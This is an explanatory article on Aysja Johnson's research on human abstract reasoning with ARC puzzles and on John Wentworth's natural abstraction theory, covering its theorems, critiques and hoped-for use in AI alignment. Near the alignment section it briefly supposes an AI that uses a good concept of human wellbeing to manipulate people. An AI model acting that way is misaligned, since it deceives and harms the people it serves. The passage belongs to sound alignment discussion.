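# Aysja Johnson's background and abstraction research with John Wentworth

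## Who Aysja Johnson is and how the work with Wentworth came about

Aysja Johnson is a researcher who studied human abstract reasoning as a graduate student at New York University (NYU) and later worked on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. This work includes research on abstraction with the independent researcher John Wentworth and criticism of AI companies' safety policies. Johnson posts as "aysja" on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI where much alignment research first appears.

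On the forum, an idea may remain in a blog post or an aside in a comment for years before anyone writes a paper about it, and people who helped develop it may never be listed as authors. This is probably part of the reason Johnson's share of the abstraction research is hard to determine.

### Agents and abstractions

Wentworth works on agent foundations, the search for a general theory of what agents, goals and world models are. An agent is anything that steers its surroundings toward some outcomes and away from others, and a world model is whatever it uses to predict what will happen. Researchers pursue this theory because they worry that engineers cannot reliably give a machine a goal until somebody can define what it means for a machine to have one.

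Researchers disagree about where to begin. According to the explainer *What is John Wentworth's research agenda?*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that did much of the early work in the field, lists the properties a good theory should have, then looks for mathematics that satisfies them. Wentworth starts from things that already exist, such as financial markets or the bacterium *E. coli*, and asks what types of agent a given selection pressure tends to produce. Such pressures include evolution and stochastic gradient descent, which trains a neural network through many small corrections.

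An abstraction is a summary of a system that keeps the information needed for some purpose and drops the rest. A subway map keeps the order of the stations but drops the distances between them, which passengers don't need but somebody digging a tunnel would. Abstractions can also arise without any thinking. *Why Are Bacteria So Simple?*, a LessWrong essay on genomes, includes a speculative sketch of how one could evolve. In it, an organism has one gene for a hormone that makes it seek food and another for an enzyme that breaks down glucose, and a separate regulator switches each gene on or off. A copying error duplicates one of the regulators, and over many generations the spare copy mutates until it controls both genes, so that a stressed organism stops seeking food and burning glucose at the same time. That regulator now carries a single piece of information, roughly "this organism is under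 stress", without any detail about hormones or sugar.

Evolution could also produce regulators that control other regulators. Real genomes do contain very high-level switches. For example, if a biologist forces the gene Pax6 to turn on in a fly's leg, an entire eye grows there.

Johnson came to the subject by studying human reasoning. Wentworth wants a theory of abstraction that applies to anything that learns or evolves, including people and neural networks.

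### Johnson from NYU to AI policy

The most direct source on Johnson's academic years is an undated speaker biography on Underline, a website that hosts conference talks. It describes Johnson as a second-year graduate student in NYU's computation and cognition lab, interested in human sense-making, open-ended reasoning and the relation between human and machine intelligence. It doesn't indicate whether Johnson later finished a degree. The page lists one talk, "Fast and Flexible: Human program induction in abstract reasoning tasks", which Johnson wrote with three co-authors. Program induction means working out a procedure from examples of what it does. The tasks were grid puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a test that the AI researcher François Chollet devised in 2019.

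By 2024 Johnson, who posts on LessWrong as aysja, was writing mostly about AI companies, and occasionally about religious ritual or how Darwin arrived at natural selection. Johnson's LessWrong comments that year examined the companies' scaling policies, which set out the dangerous abilities a company will test its models for and what it will do if it finds them. Johnson objected that these policies left nearly every hard decision to the company's own judgement.

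Funding for the same line of work followed. An aggregator of grant records lists an early 2025 stipend of $100,000 to Johnson from the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund that pays many individual researchers directly. The listed purpose is to analyse AI labs' scaling policies over a year and a half, which works out to about $67,000 a year. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the fund's report on its grants from January 2022 to that month, includes the fund manager Oliver Habryka's rule of thumb for stipends, which is to subtract 30 percent from what the person could earn in industry, then add something back for the costs of self-employment. Johnson's rate looks low by that rule, at least for somebody who could work in AI research. But Habryka was already wondering whether the fund should cut its stipends substantially, because the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange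 FTX had left less money for such causes. The work may also have been part-time.

The stipend is for policy analysis, and nothing in its description concerns abstraction, so it is not evidence of when or for how long Johnson worked with Wentworth.

### John Wentworth

John Wentworth was working independently when Filan (2022) interviewed him in May 2022 for the podcast episode *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*. He was mainly trying to give abstraction an exact mathematical definition. This work was motivated by the natural abstraction hypothesis, the claim that many different minds, human and artificial, come to use roughly the same high-level concepts because of how the world is structured.

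Wentworth published a plan for solving alignment in 2021 and has returned to it in yearly posts, at least up to *the plan 2025 update* (2025). The first step was to clear up basic confusions about what agents are. The second was ambitious value learning, meaning an AI that correctly learns human values and then acts on them. In *The Plan − 2022 Update*, Wentworth (2022) kept the first step but loosened the second, and now intended to choose what target to aim an AI at by looking at the concepts AI systems actually form.

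Wentworth had privately estimated that the whole project would take about eight years, with three for the core theory and five for getting it to work on real systems, allowing for some overlap. In late 2022 he thought he was on schedule. He said that Paul Christiano and Scott Garrabrant, two other prominent alignment theorists, had arrived at roughly the same problem by early that year, and that researchers who study the insides of neural networks were approaching it from the experimental side. He gave a 40 percent chance that within a year or two the field as a whole would be working mainly on decoding the internal language of neural networks.

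Wentworth did less research that year than he had planned. He had accepted nearly every invitation to a conference or workshop in the first half of 2022, which he later considered a mistake. He spent much of the remaining time training newcomers, mostly in MATS, a program that, according to Bergal and colleagues, pairs promising alignment researchers with mentors for eight weeks. He believed his version of the training saved participants at least three years of working through the same bad first ideas, but he offered no comparison group to support that estimate.

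The Long-Term Future Fund had supported Wentworth before, and it backed him again in late 2021. The fund's report on that round, *December 2021*, by Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, lists his $50,000 for six months of general research among the grants they found most exciting. Evan Hubinger, who evaluated the application, thought Wentworth was experienced enough to choose his own problems. A private funder provided the money on the fund's recommendation, because research that open-ended might have gone beyond what a charity may fund.

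Records show a larger grant of $180,000 in September 2022 for applications of natural abstraction. The narrower purpose fits Wentworth's report a few months later that theory had gone faster than he expected and practice somewhat slower. He called this pattern a potential red flag, since it can mean that a theory is losing touch with reality, but he judged the gap too small to worry about yet.

### What is known of the collaboration

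Brief descriptions of Johnson's career mention research on abstraction with Wentworth but offer little further detail. They don't give dates, distinguish Johnson's contributions from Wentworth's, or cite a joint publication. How the two came to work together is also undocumented.

Wentworth's reports from these years name other people. His 2022 update doesn't mention Johnson, but it does mention Jeffery Andrade. He and Wentworth each tried to calculate natural abstractions in the Game of Life, a simulated grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules. The attempts "basically did not work". In *The Plan − 2023 Version*, Wentworth (2023) wrote that natural abstraction had been his main focus "for the past few years". The colleague he refers to in the comments is someone called David. The two had spent the previous month on ways of redirecting a trained model by changing its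 internals. If the work went unexpectedly well, Wentworth wanted to turn it into a product for controlling image generators and language models, on the theory that the large AI companies would then come to them.

Little can be inferred from Johnson's absence from the 2022 post. Wentworth had not written up the Game of Life attempts or a more successful experiment on a network that generates images, and he had not yet turned a proof he was pleased with into a paper. He had trained a number of people that year and named none of them. Even a prospective funder found the program hard to follow from outside. In the LessWrong dialogue *Trying to understand John Wentworth's research agenda*, a Long-Term Future Fund evaluator assessing a further application told Wentworth that he had not written much about his current central direction.

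So much is unpublished that Johnson could have worked with Wentworth for months without leaving a public record, or they could have had only a few conversations. Public sources don't show which, so credit for particular theorems and experiments has to stay with the people who put their names to them.

Aysja Johnson and Aysajan Eziz are different people, though both have worked with Wentworth or been funded to do so. The 2021 grants report by Bergal and colleagues includes $45,000 for Eziz to spend nine months as Wentworth's apprentice "in solving problems-we-don't-understand". Habryka, who evaluated the application, knew little about Eziz but was keen to see more people working with Wentworth. A quick search for "Aysja" and "Wentworth" could easily turn up this apprenticeship, and its dates could be mistaken for the missing dates in Johnson's career.

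Whatever brought them together, Johnson and Wentworth share an interest in how minds settle on particular rules or concepts. People solving the puzzles in the NYU study look at a few examples and settle on one of the countless rules that would fit. Wentworth asks why different minds that look at the same world should settle on the same concepts. His theory has to cover people, so careful observation of how they pick a rule, and where they go wrong, helps test it.

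## The NYU experiment on human abstract reasoning

Chollet's Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) contains 1,000 grid puzzles, each with its own rule, for testing AI systems. The solver usually sees two to six pairs of coloured grids in which the rule has turned the first grid into the second. The solver then gets a new grid and has to draw the result of applying the rule to it.

Johnson, Vong and colleagues (2021) use a puzzle they call the box alignment task as their main example in *Fast and flexible*. It has three example pairs, and each input contains a red, a yellow and a blue shape at different heights. A solver might first notice that the output contains the same three shapes in the same colours, and then that the blue one hasn't moved. The red and yellow shapes have moved only up or down, and they end up level with the blue one. So the rule may be "slide red and yellow until they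 line up with blue". The solver checks this against the other two pairs and applies it to the new grid. The solver has to work out without instructions that a patch of red cells counts as one thing and that blue is the shape to watch.

ARC was very hard for programs in 2021. Machine learning had done best where it could train on huge numbers of similar examples, and ARC gives only a handful for each rule. The solver also has to produce the whole answer, including the size of the grid, rather than pick from multiple choices. With ten colours available, a 10-by-10 grid can be filled in 10^100 ways. The program that won a contest on Kaggle, a website for machine learning competitions, solved 21% of the contest's test set. It searched through combinations of small hand-written functions, such as "Move" and "count", for one that reproduced the examples. The number of combinations grows very quickly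 with each added step (a hundred functions give a million three-step combinations), and the search fails if the puzzle needs an idea that the programmers didn't include.

### The 2021 study

One person had designed all the puzzles, and Johnson and three co-authors, Wai Keen Vong, Brenden Lake and Todd Gureckis, knew of nobody who had measured how well ordinary people did on them. If most people failed too, 21% might be a respectable score.

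The researchers recruited 95 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small online jobs for pay. They drew 40 puzzles at random from a restricted part of ARC's training set, which is public and meant for developing programs. Each person got 10 puzzles, so about 23 people tried each one. Participants had three attempts per puzzle and learned after each attempt only whether it was right. After the first attempt, before they knew the result, they also wrote down the rule in their own words. If that attempt had failed, they did so again later.

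On the average puzzle, 83.8% of participants found the answer within three attempts. Participants solved an average of 8.38 puzzles out of 10, according to the paper's results section, though the abstract gives a rounder 80%. The most common score was a perfect 10. Puzzles that involved logic, rotations or flips tended to be hardest, and only 38.1% of participants solved the most difficult one. Participants spent about three minutes on each puzzle, including an average of 36 seconds looking at it before they did anything.

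The Kaggle program solved 23 of the same 40 puzzles (57.5%). People were clearly ahead, though by less than the 21% figure suggests. The training puzzles were public, so the programmers could design their functions with them in mind, which is probably partly why the program did so much better on them than on the test set.

### How people worked

The researchers recorded every change that participants made to their grids. For each puzzle, they drew a map with a dot for every grid state that someone reached and a line for every action that led from one state to another. In the box alignment puzzle, most people began by resizing the blank grid or copying the test input into it. Their routes then varied a good deal, but many converged on a few intermediate grids, which the researchers call bottleneck states.

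These bottlenecks matched whole objects. People who started from a blank grid drew one complete shape at a time, while those who had copied the input moved the red and yellow shapes into place. Johnson and colleagues took this as a sign that people plan in terms of objects, and suspected that programs do not.

That is plausible, but the evidence is fairly weak. The researchers identified the bottlenecks by looking at the maps, without a statistical test, and their main example is a puzzle whose rule is about moving objects. The editing tools may also have contributed. Participants could select a block of cells or fill a connected area with one colour, so it was convenient to finish one shape at a time however they were thinking about the puzzle.

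The errors support the same conclusion. On the box alignment task, people's most frequent wrong answers had the right shapes and colours and got one direction of the alignment right. The program's wrong answers had the right colours, but it stretched some shapes badly and seemed to wrap one around the edge of the grid. The researchers had trouble finding a good measure of how close an answer was, so this comparison, too, was made only by eye.

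The written descriptions averaged 20 words. Puzzles with longer descriptions had lower accuracy, with a correlation of −0.50, so description length accounts for about a quarter of the variation in accuracy between puzzles. A rule with more steps takes more words to explain and is also harder to work out, so the correlation doesn't show that a lack of short words makes a puzzle hard. People describing the same puzzle used similar vocabulary. The researchers divided the number of different words in a puzzle's descriptions by the total number of words, and got 0.41 on average. When they shuffled descriptions between puzzles, the figure rose to 0.68.

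Johnson and colleagues thought these results were a problem for language-of-thought theories, in which people reason by combining a fixed stock of mental symbols into programs, favouring short ones that fit the examples. But the participants used a wide range of words for shapes and transformations, and a couple of them called a cell beside one of the boxes a "tail". The researchers suggested that people bring in everyday concepts as they need them, perhaps with ordinary language as a scaffold. They may be right, but participants wrote these descriptions after submitting an answer, so somebody could have reasoned with a few simple symbols and still used a word like "tail" to explain the result.

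### Larger studies of people

The sample of forty puzzles was small and not quite representative, because the researchers had left out any puzzle with more than one test grid or an output larger than 15 by 15. They called their results preliminary and asked for a study with a wider range of puzzles.

In *H-ARC*, LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024) tested 1,729 people on all 400 training puzzles and on the 400 harder puzzles of the public evaluation set. Vong, Lake and Gureckis all worked on the paper, and its acknowledgements credit Johnson with gathering the results of the first few hundred people who tried the training puzzles. People averaged 76.2% on the training puzzles and 64.2% on the evaluation puzzles, again with three attempts. About a quarter of those who started on the evaluation puzzles dropped out before the end, so that average is less certain, and the team gives a range of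 55.9% to 68.9%.

The 2021 figure was therefore somewhat high for ARC as a whole. The limit on grid size probably explains little of this, because LeGris and colleagues found only a weak link between output size and difficulty on the training set and none on the evaluation set. The main conclusion held up well, since 790 of the 800 puzzles were solved by at least one person, although only about ten people tried each.

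The larger study also showed that people's mistakes are not always near misses. When people got an evaluation puzzle wrong, the grid they submitted had the wrong dimensions about 26% of the time, compared with roughly 10% or less for two AI systems from 2024. People were better at recovering from mistakes, though. A second attempt raised their accuracy on the evaluation set by about a quarter, compared with less than a tenth for the AI systems.

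In both studies each person saw only a few puzzles, so neither could show much about practice. In *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving*, Ahn, Do and colleagues (2026) gave 260 people up to 75 training-set puzzles each, in a version they call CogARC. The 40 people supervised on a video call solved 89.5%. The 220 who took part online solved 80.1%, after the researchers excluded 13 others who solved ten puzzles or fewer. Over two hours the online group got faster at starting each puzzle but slightly less accurate, perhaps because they were tired. Practice evidently didn't make them better at finding rules, which fits the 2021 finding that people can solve these puzzles with almost no training.

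Ahn and colleagues also measured how much each pair of participants' edits to the same grid overlapped, which Johnson's team had mostly judged by eye. Edits overlapped much more on easy puzzles than on hard ones (the correlation between overlap and difficulty was −0.83). Some of this is to be expected, since people who arrive at the same correct grid have to colour many of the same cells. But people also made the same mistakes. On one pattern-completion puzzle, 54 people got the right answer at the first attempt, while more than 54 submitted one of three wrong answers. People who submitted the same wrong answer had probably seen the same wrong rule in the examples.

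### How AI models score now

People led AI systems on the puzzles in 2021 and still did in 2024, when people in the study by LeGris and colleagues solved 60.2% of the evaluation set and the better of the two AI systems solved 42% in two attempts. People have since lost that lead. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the competitions, now calls the original puzzles ARC-AGI-1 and has released two more versions.

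ARC-AGI-2 is a harder set of grid puzzles. According to the forum post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, its makers included only puzzles that at least two people had solved within two attempts. The winning program of 2025 scored 24.03% on the private test. In the results of December 4, 2026, a system by Yi-Chia Chen scored 91.25%, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). Three other teams passed 85%.

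ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small games with no stated rules or goal. Players must experiment to learn what the buttons do and how to win. The score depends on how many actions a system needs compared with first-time human players, and 100% means it finishes every level at least as efficiently as they do. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the best verified score for a leading model as 0.51% at launch and 7.78% in July. By December, Faisal reports, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led on the standard setup with 81.2%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on that setup and 100% with software that let it keep its reasoning from one move to the next. People remember their reasoning between moves, so the second setup is arguably the fairer comparison.

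The way these models play looks a little like what Johnson's team was studying. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, an earlier version of the OpenAI model wrote each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand for planning moves. It needed fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels.

A high score doesn't show whether a model reasons as people do. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) criticises the common assumption that benchmark accuracy is a good proxy for the underlying ability. A model could produce the right grid using a rule that no person would think of. To check for this, researchers need records of how people solve the puzzles, such as the action sequences and descriptions from NYU. These records are still useful, even though the comparison with the Kaggle program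 is long out of date.

### Two questions about abstraction

The 2021 paper on the NYU experiment doesn't mention Wentworth or AI alignment, and there is no known statement from Johnson that the experiment led to the work with Wentworth.

Johnson and colleagues studied how people get from three examples to a rule by analysing what they did, wrote and got wrong. Their findings might apply only to humans. Wentworth, by contrast, mainly uses mathematics to study which summaries any mind would tend to form because of how the world is structured.

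ARC can do little to settle his question. Chollet built the puzzles around basic ideas that people already share, such as objects and counting. People might therefore agree on the rules because they share the designer's assumptions, even if the world favoured no particular concepts. The CogARC participants who made identical mistakes show how this can happen, since they agreed on something other than the puzzle's rule.

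## What the theory of natural abstraction says

Wentworth suggests that different minds might settle on the same concepts because, for most purposes, only a little information about any system is useful. His 2021 project introduction, *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, divides the hypothesis into three claims. Abstractability is the claim that, for most physical systems, the information relevant far from the system takes far fewer numbers to write down than the system itself. Human-compatibility is the claim that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language. Convergence is the claim that a wide variety of minds learn roughly the same summaries.

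Any of these could be true without the others. Wentworth considered abstractability and human-compatibility empirical questions. He hoped to test them by simulating realistic systems in detail, calculating what information survives at a distance, and checking whether people would recognise it. For convergence, he ideally wanted theorems about which minds learn which abstractions, but he wasn't yet sure what those theorems should be. He ultimately wanted to build a kind of thermometer for abstractions, which would list the abstractions in any environment in a standard form.

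In April 2021 Wentworth ran a first calculation on random networks of variables with simple linear relations and some noise. For regions of 110 variables that were far apart, he found that roughly 3 to 10 numbers, depending on how one counts, could summarize the connection between two regions. This supports abstractability in a toy setting. It gives little evidence about human-compatibility, because people don't have concepts for parts of a random network.

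### Information that survives at a distance

Let X be the full details of a system and Y something far away from it. An abstraction of X is a summary f(X) that satisfies

P(Y | X) = P(Y | f(X))

In other words, someone who knows only the summary can predict Y as well as someone who knows every detail of X. For a resistor in a circuit, the summary is its resistance. The positions of its molecules don't affect a component on the other side of the board.

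The same summary has to work for every Y that is far enough away, where "far" means that many noisy variables lie in between. Without this requirement, almost any summary would qualify, since one could consider only the Ys it happens to be informative about.

Wentworth expects small summaries to exist because noise and chaos destroy most details. If balls bounce around in a sealed box without losing energy, the slightest uncertainty about where they started grows until nobody can predict their positions. But the number of balls, their total energy and the volume of the box stay the same. Anyone predicting the distant future of the box can use only those quantities, however clever they are.

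*The Telephone Theorem*, which Wentworth posted in August 2021, makes this idea mathematical. It is named after the game in which players whisper a message down a line. Call the original message M0 and the later versions M1, M2 and so on. The mutual information between M0 and a later version measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. It can't increase along the line, because each version depends only on the one before, and it can't fall below zero, so it has to level off. Once it has nearly done so, each further step loses almost nothing, so the players are passing on the remaining information almost perfectly.

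Perfect transmission requires what Wentworth calls a deterministic constraint. *Making the Telephone Theorem and Its Proof Precise* gives an exact version for variables with finitely many possible values. Two neighbouring messages, Mn and Mn+1, carry the same amount of information about M0 exactly when there are functions f and g such that

f(Mn) = g(Mn+1) with probability 1

and these functions keep everything the two messages reveal about M0. In the game, the players may garble the words but preserve the length of the message. In the box, the total energy at one moment equals the total energy at the next.

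The constraint may also become exact only in the limit. Suppose somebody cuts two pieces of string to match an original, throws the original away, cuts two more pieces to match each of those, and keeps going. Each cut adds an independent random error with standard deviation σ. Individual strings become less reliable with each round, but the average length changes less and less from one round to the next. After n rounds the average has a standard error of σ√(1 − 1/2ⁿ), which never exceeds σ, so the average still gives the original length to within about the error of a single cut, however many rounds there are.

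The theorem is correct, and Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023) proved it formally in *Natural Abstractions*, but how much it explains is less clear. In a comment he labelled uncharitable, Leon Lang wrote that the mathematics seemed close to a tautology, since to predict M0 one only needs to keep the probabilities that the latest message gives for M0, and in the long run those probabilities stop changing. He also noted that the theorem is about predicting one fixed thing, M0. An abstraction is supposed to help predict many distant things at once, and the theorem doesn't show that a single summary can do that.

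### Redundant information and the form of summaries

In 2022 Wentworth proposed another definition, which might get around this problem. He defined abstractions as the information that a system holds redundantly, in many places. For example, one can estimate a gear's rotation speed from any small patch of its metal, whereas the jiggling of a particular atom shows up only in that atom's immediate surroundings.

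To define redundancy exactly, Wentworth imagines erasing one variable in a system and drawing a new value for it at random, given the values of all the others. He then repeats this with other variables for a very long time. Each redraw loses any information that only that variable held but restores what it shared with many others. Whatever information is left at the end counts as redundant.

The copies have to be very accurate, or there have to be a lot of them. If the system is just a coin on a table and a perfect record of which side is up, each restores the other forever. If the record has a 10% chance of being wrong, 100 steps erase nearly all the information about which side was up at the start.

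Wentworth argued that any information that survives the telephone game also survives this resampling, so one summary should work in every direction. But his argument assumed infinitely many variables, and he left some difficult questions about limits for a mathematician to resolve. Chan, Lang and Jenner could only sketch this step, and weren't sure a full proof was possible.

He also wanted to know what form the summaries take. Statisticians call a summary "sufficient" if it keeps everything in the data that bears on what they are trying to estimate. For data from a normal distribution (the bell curve), the sample mean and variance are sufficient, whether there are ten data points or a million. The Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorem shows that a sufficient summary of independent draws from a single distribution can stay small as the data grow only if the distribution belongs to the exponential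 family, which includes the normal distribution. The summary is then a sum with one term for each data point.

Wentworth generalised the theorem to variables that influence one another, as long as each has only a few direct neighbours. Some variables may not fit the pattern, but if the summary consists of D numbers and each variable has at most k neighbours, there are fewer than k²D exceptions. In a network wired like a basic logic circuit, k is 6, so there are fewer than 360 exceptions for a ten-number summary, which would hardly matter in a network of millions of variables.

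If natural abstractions always took this form, a program could store each one as a short list of sums instead of a whole probability distribution. Chan, Lang and Jenner proved the generalised theorem, apart from some technical conditions that they still had to clarify. But Wentworth told them that his proof of the connection to redundant information was wrong, and that he thought there was an 80% chance that the claim itself was false.

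### Soares's objection

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a review of Wentworth's research in March 2023. He was sympathetic to the goal, having independently come up with much the same idea. He pointed out that even a superintelligence predicting the speed of one gas particle far in the future can do no better than use the average energy, unless it can simulate the whole system exactly. He hoped concepts such as "tree" and "window" might turn out to be a messier version of the same thing. But he thought Wentworth had oversold his technical results.

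Soares had questioned Wentworth for many hours, including on a delayed journey that lasted about 36 hours. As far as he could tell, the theorem about redundant information worked only with infinitely many variables. He found a case in which the mutual information in the infinite system differed from the value it approached as finite systems grew. Such a theorem may not be informative about a large finite system, such as all the windows in the world.

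Soares also objected to how Wentworth described the results. Wentworth had written in *The Telephone Theorem* that his theorems show that human abstractions are estimates of deterministic constraints in the world, but Soares couldn't find the mathematics to support this.

Wentworth replied that their conversations took place more than a year earlier, when he was especially optimistic about how widely his mathematics applied. He admitted that he had "definitely underestimated" how hard it would be to extend the results to finite approximations, but doubted that this explained the whole disagreement. Another commenter, who asked Wentworth about his progress every month or two, had never felt misled, because Wentworth always described the mathematics as tentative. That may well be true of their conversations, but the claim in *The Telephone Theorem* was much less tentative, and Soares was right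 to object to it.

### Natural latents

Wentworth's later work deals with finite systems directly. It is based on natural latents, which he began to write about in 2023 and developed with David Lorell, probably the David from his comments that year. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives the current theorems, and Johnson is not an author. The survey entry *Natural abstractions* estimates that the equivalent of one to ten full-time researchers work on the subject.

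A latent variable is one that nobody observes directly but that helps explain the things people do observe. Let X1 and X2 be two parts of the world that an agent can observe, and let Λ be a latent variable in the agent's model of them. Λ is a natural latent if it satisfies two conditions:

- **Mediation:** P(X1, X2 | Λ) = P(X1 | Λ) P(X2 | Λ). For somebody who already knows Λ, looking at X1 gives no further help in predicting X2.
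- **Redundancy:** Λ = f1(X1) = f2(X2) for some functions f1 and f2. Either part alone is enough to work out Λ.

Mediation means that Λ must include everything that connects the two parts, and redundancy means that it can't include anything found in only one of them. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium very nearly meets both conditions. Any reasonably large chunk of the gas is enough to measure it, and once the temperature is known, the detailed motion in one chunk doesn't help predict the motion in another chunk far away.

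For example, suppose somebody flips a coin 1,000 times without knowing its bias (its chance of landing heads) and splits the results into two groups of 500. The bias mediates exactly between the groups, because anyone who knows that the coin lands heads 70% of the time learns nothing about the second group from the first. Redundancy holds only approximately, because each group gives a good estimate of the bias rather than its exact value. If the bias is p, the standard error of an estimate from n flips is √(p(1 − p)/n), or about 0.02 for a bias of 0.7 and 500 flips, so the two groups' estimates will usually be close.

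With only two flips, one in each group, the bias still mediates, but the standard error is about 0.46 on a scale from 0 to 1. A single head is compatible with a bias of 0.7, 0.5 or 0.9, so redundancy fails.

No other latent can exactly meet both conditions in this case. If each flip alone determined Λ, Λ would have to be the same for heads-heads as for heads-tails, since the first flip is the same in both. The second flip would likewise make it the same for heads-tails as for tails-tails, and so on, so Λ would be a constant. But a constant can't mediate between the flips, because they are correlated. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, the two flips match two thirds of the time.

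Some systems have no natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell show that an exact one exists only if X1 and X2 are independent given the value of a deterministic constraint between them. This is the same kind of constraint that carries information in the telephone theorem.

### Why two agents' latents must match

Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about X1 and X2 but explain them with different latents, ΛA and ΛB. If both latents are natural, each must determine the other.

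Since Alice's latent satisfies redundancy, ΛA = f1(X1) = f2(X2). Since Bob's satisfies mediation, X1 and X2 are independent given ΛB, and so are f1(X1) and f2(X2). But both of these equal ΛA, so ΛA is independent of itself given ΛB. This is possible only if ΛA doesn't vary once ΛB is fixed, so Bob's latent determines Alice's. The same argument with the names swapped shows that Alice's determines Bob's. Their latents might look different, as temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit do, but they contain the same information.

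If Alice's latent is natural, she can be sure of working it out from any latent of Bob's that mediates, even if his isn't natural. Wentworth and Lorell also prove that only a natural latent gives her this guarantee. Bob could use all of X1 as his latent, since X1 mediates, so Alice's latent must be a function of X1. He could also use X2, so hers must be a function of X2 as well, which is the redundancy condition.

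This theorem is the closest the theory comes to proving convergence, but it assumes that Alice and Bob already agree in their predictions and in how they divide the world into X1 and X2. It also doesn't show that real minds use natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell argue for that only informally. They say that a system that can pass along only a little information should favour the smallest variable that mediates, and that a system that can't rely on any single input should favour information that appears in all of its inputs.

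### Error bounds and remaining gaps

Real systems meet the two conditions only approximately, so the theorem needs a bound on the error. Wentworth and Lorell measure errors in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin flip. The mediation error, ε_med, is the mutual information between X1 and X2 that remains for somebody who knows Bob's latent. The redundancy error, ε_red, is the most uncertainty about Alice's latent that can remain, on average, after looking at only one part. They prove that

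H(ΛA | ΛB) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

where the left-hand side is the uncertainty that remains about Alice's latent for somebody who knows Bob's.

In their worked example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, with all biases equally likely at the start, and takes the median, which shows whether heads or tails came up more often. She then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two medians nearly always agree unless the coin is close to fair, and the second batch leaves an average of only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first median. The bias mediates exactly between the batches, so by the theorem it determines the first median to within 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. Because the first batch determines its own median perfectly, only one of the two redundancy errors counts, and the bound drops to 0.058 bits.

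This answers Soares's complaint about infinity, since the bound holds for two finite batches of flips. The result doesn't deal with everyday objects such as windows. Wentworth and Lorell's main examples are gases, dice and simple random processes, whose natural latents are fairly easy to guess in advance.

The bound also gets worse as the number of parts grows. Treating 1,000 die rolls as 1,000 separate parts gives a poor result, so they recommend grouping the rolls into two sets of 500. When nobody can guess the latent, *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* describes a way to compute one that is guaranteed to be not much worse than the best available, so if the method finds only a bad latent, no very good one exists.

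The coin example has another difficulty, because 500 flips can't determine the exact bias to every decimal place. The flips usually do determine the bias rounded to the nearest tenth, but with the rounded value mediation is no longer exact, because the first group of flips still helps to distinguish 0.68 from 0.72. Researchers therefore distinguish two kinds of natural latent. With a deterministic latent, each part nearly determines its value. With a stochastic latent, like the exact bias, some uncertainty remains, but either part gives nearly all the information that both would give together.

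The 2025 theorems are about deterministic latents. It would be convenient if every good stochastic latent came with a deterministic one that was almost as good, and in August 2025 Wentworth and Lorell published an intermediate result that they used to prove this. In October Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood showed that the intermediate result was wrong. Lorell (2025) repaired that step at the end of the month with a replacement that measures errors with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a different way of comparing probability distributions. Harwood, in *Alfred Harwood's Shortform*, reported that he and Gillen were still trying to prove the full claim. It may well be true, since one of them searched for counterexamples for much of a week and always found a deterministic latent with no more than about twice the error. The theorem about Alice and Bob doesn't depend on this claim.

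That theorem depends on Alice and Bob making exactly the same predictions, which no two real minds do. Its error bound allows for imperfect mediation and redundancy, but not for disagreement about what will happen. Wentworth had already pointed out in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) that mixing even a tiny amount of a different probability distribution into an agent's predictions can stop the latents from matching.

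## Why a theory of abstraction might help alignment, and the objections

Wentworth hopes that a theory of abstraction will make it easier to give an AI goals that people would endorse. He told Filan that he cares about his pants, windows and trees, and not so much about fluctuations in quantum fields. Other people are also large-scale things, which nobody thinks about particle by particle. So, he argues, anyone trying to describe human values can ignore nearly all the possible preferences about particles and consider only preferences about a much smaller set of high-level things.

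But an AI acts on its own model of the world. If nothing in that model corresponds to a tree, engineers who want the AI to protect trees can't express that goal in the AI's own concepts. They could train it on examples, but it might learn some other category that also fits them, such as green things in photographs. Either the AI's concepts have to match people's, or somebody has to be able to translate between the two.

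If the natural abstraction hypothesis is true, a capable AI probably already has a concept of trees. A mathematical theory of such concepts would help researchers find this one inside the AI and use it to specify a goal. In *Natural Abstractions*, Chan, Lang and Jenner describe an especially lucky case in which human values are a natural abstraction, so even crude alignment methods might work. In a less lucky case, AI systems would still represent many human concepts in a simple way, and people could inspect their reasoning more easily.

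Finding a concept doesn't make an AI pursue it. A system could have an excellent concept of human wellbeing and use it to manipulate people. Even with a complete theory of abstraction, engineers would still have to connect the right concept to the AI's goals.

Wentworth's favourite evidence that concepts are natural is how quickly babies learn words. There are at least 2^1,000,000 possible one-megabyte images, and in principle a word could apply to any subset of them. A learner with no expectations would need a label for practically every image, but a baby can learn "apple" from one or two examples. Babies must therefore start with strong expectations about which categories words refer to. But an AI might not share them, since evolution could have given babies expectations that suit human bodies and needs.

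### The abstraction thermometer

Researchers could use the thermometer Wentworth proposed in 2021 to compare the abstractions in a simulated world with the concepts people use and with the internal structures of networks trained on that world. If all three matched across many worlds and types of network, that would be good evidence for the hypothesis.

It could also help with interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. Wentworth thinks researchers in that field are too quick to label what they find in a network without a mathematical account of what the label refers to in the environment. A researcher who calls a neuron a "tree detector" may have tested it on only a few hundred pictures. The thermometer would give an independent description of what the neuron is supposed to detect.

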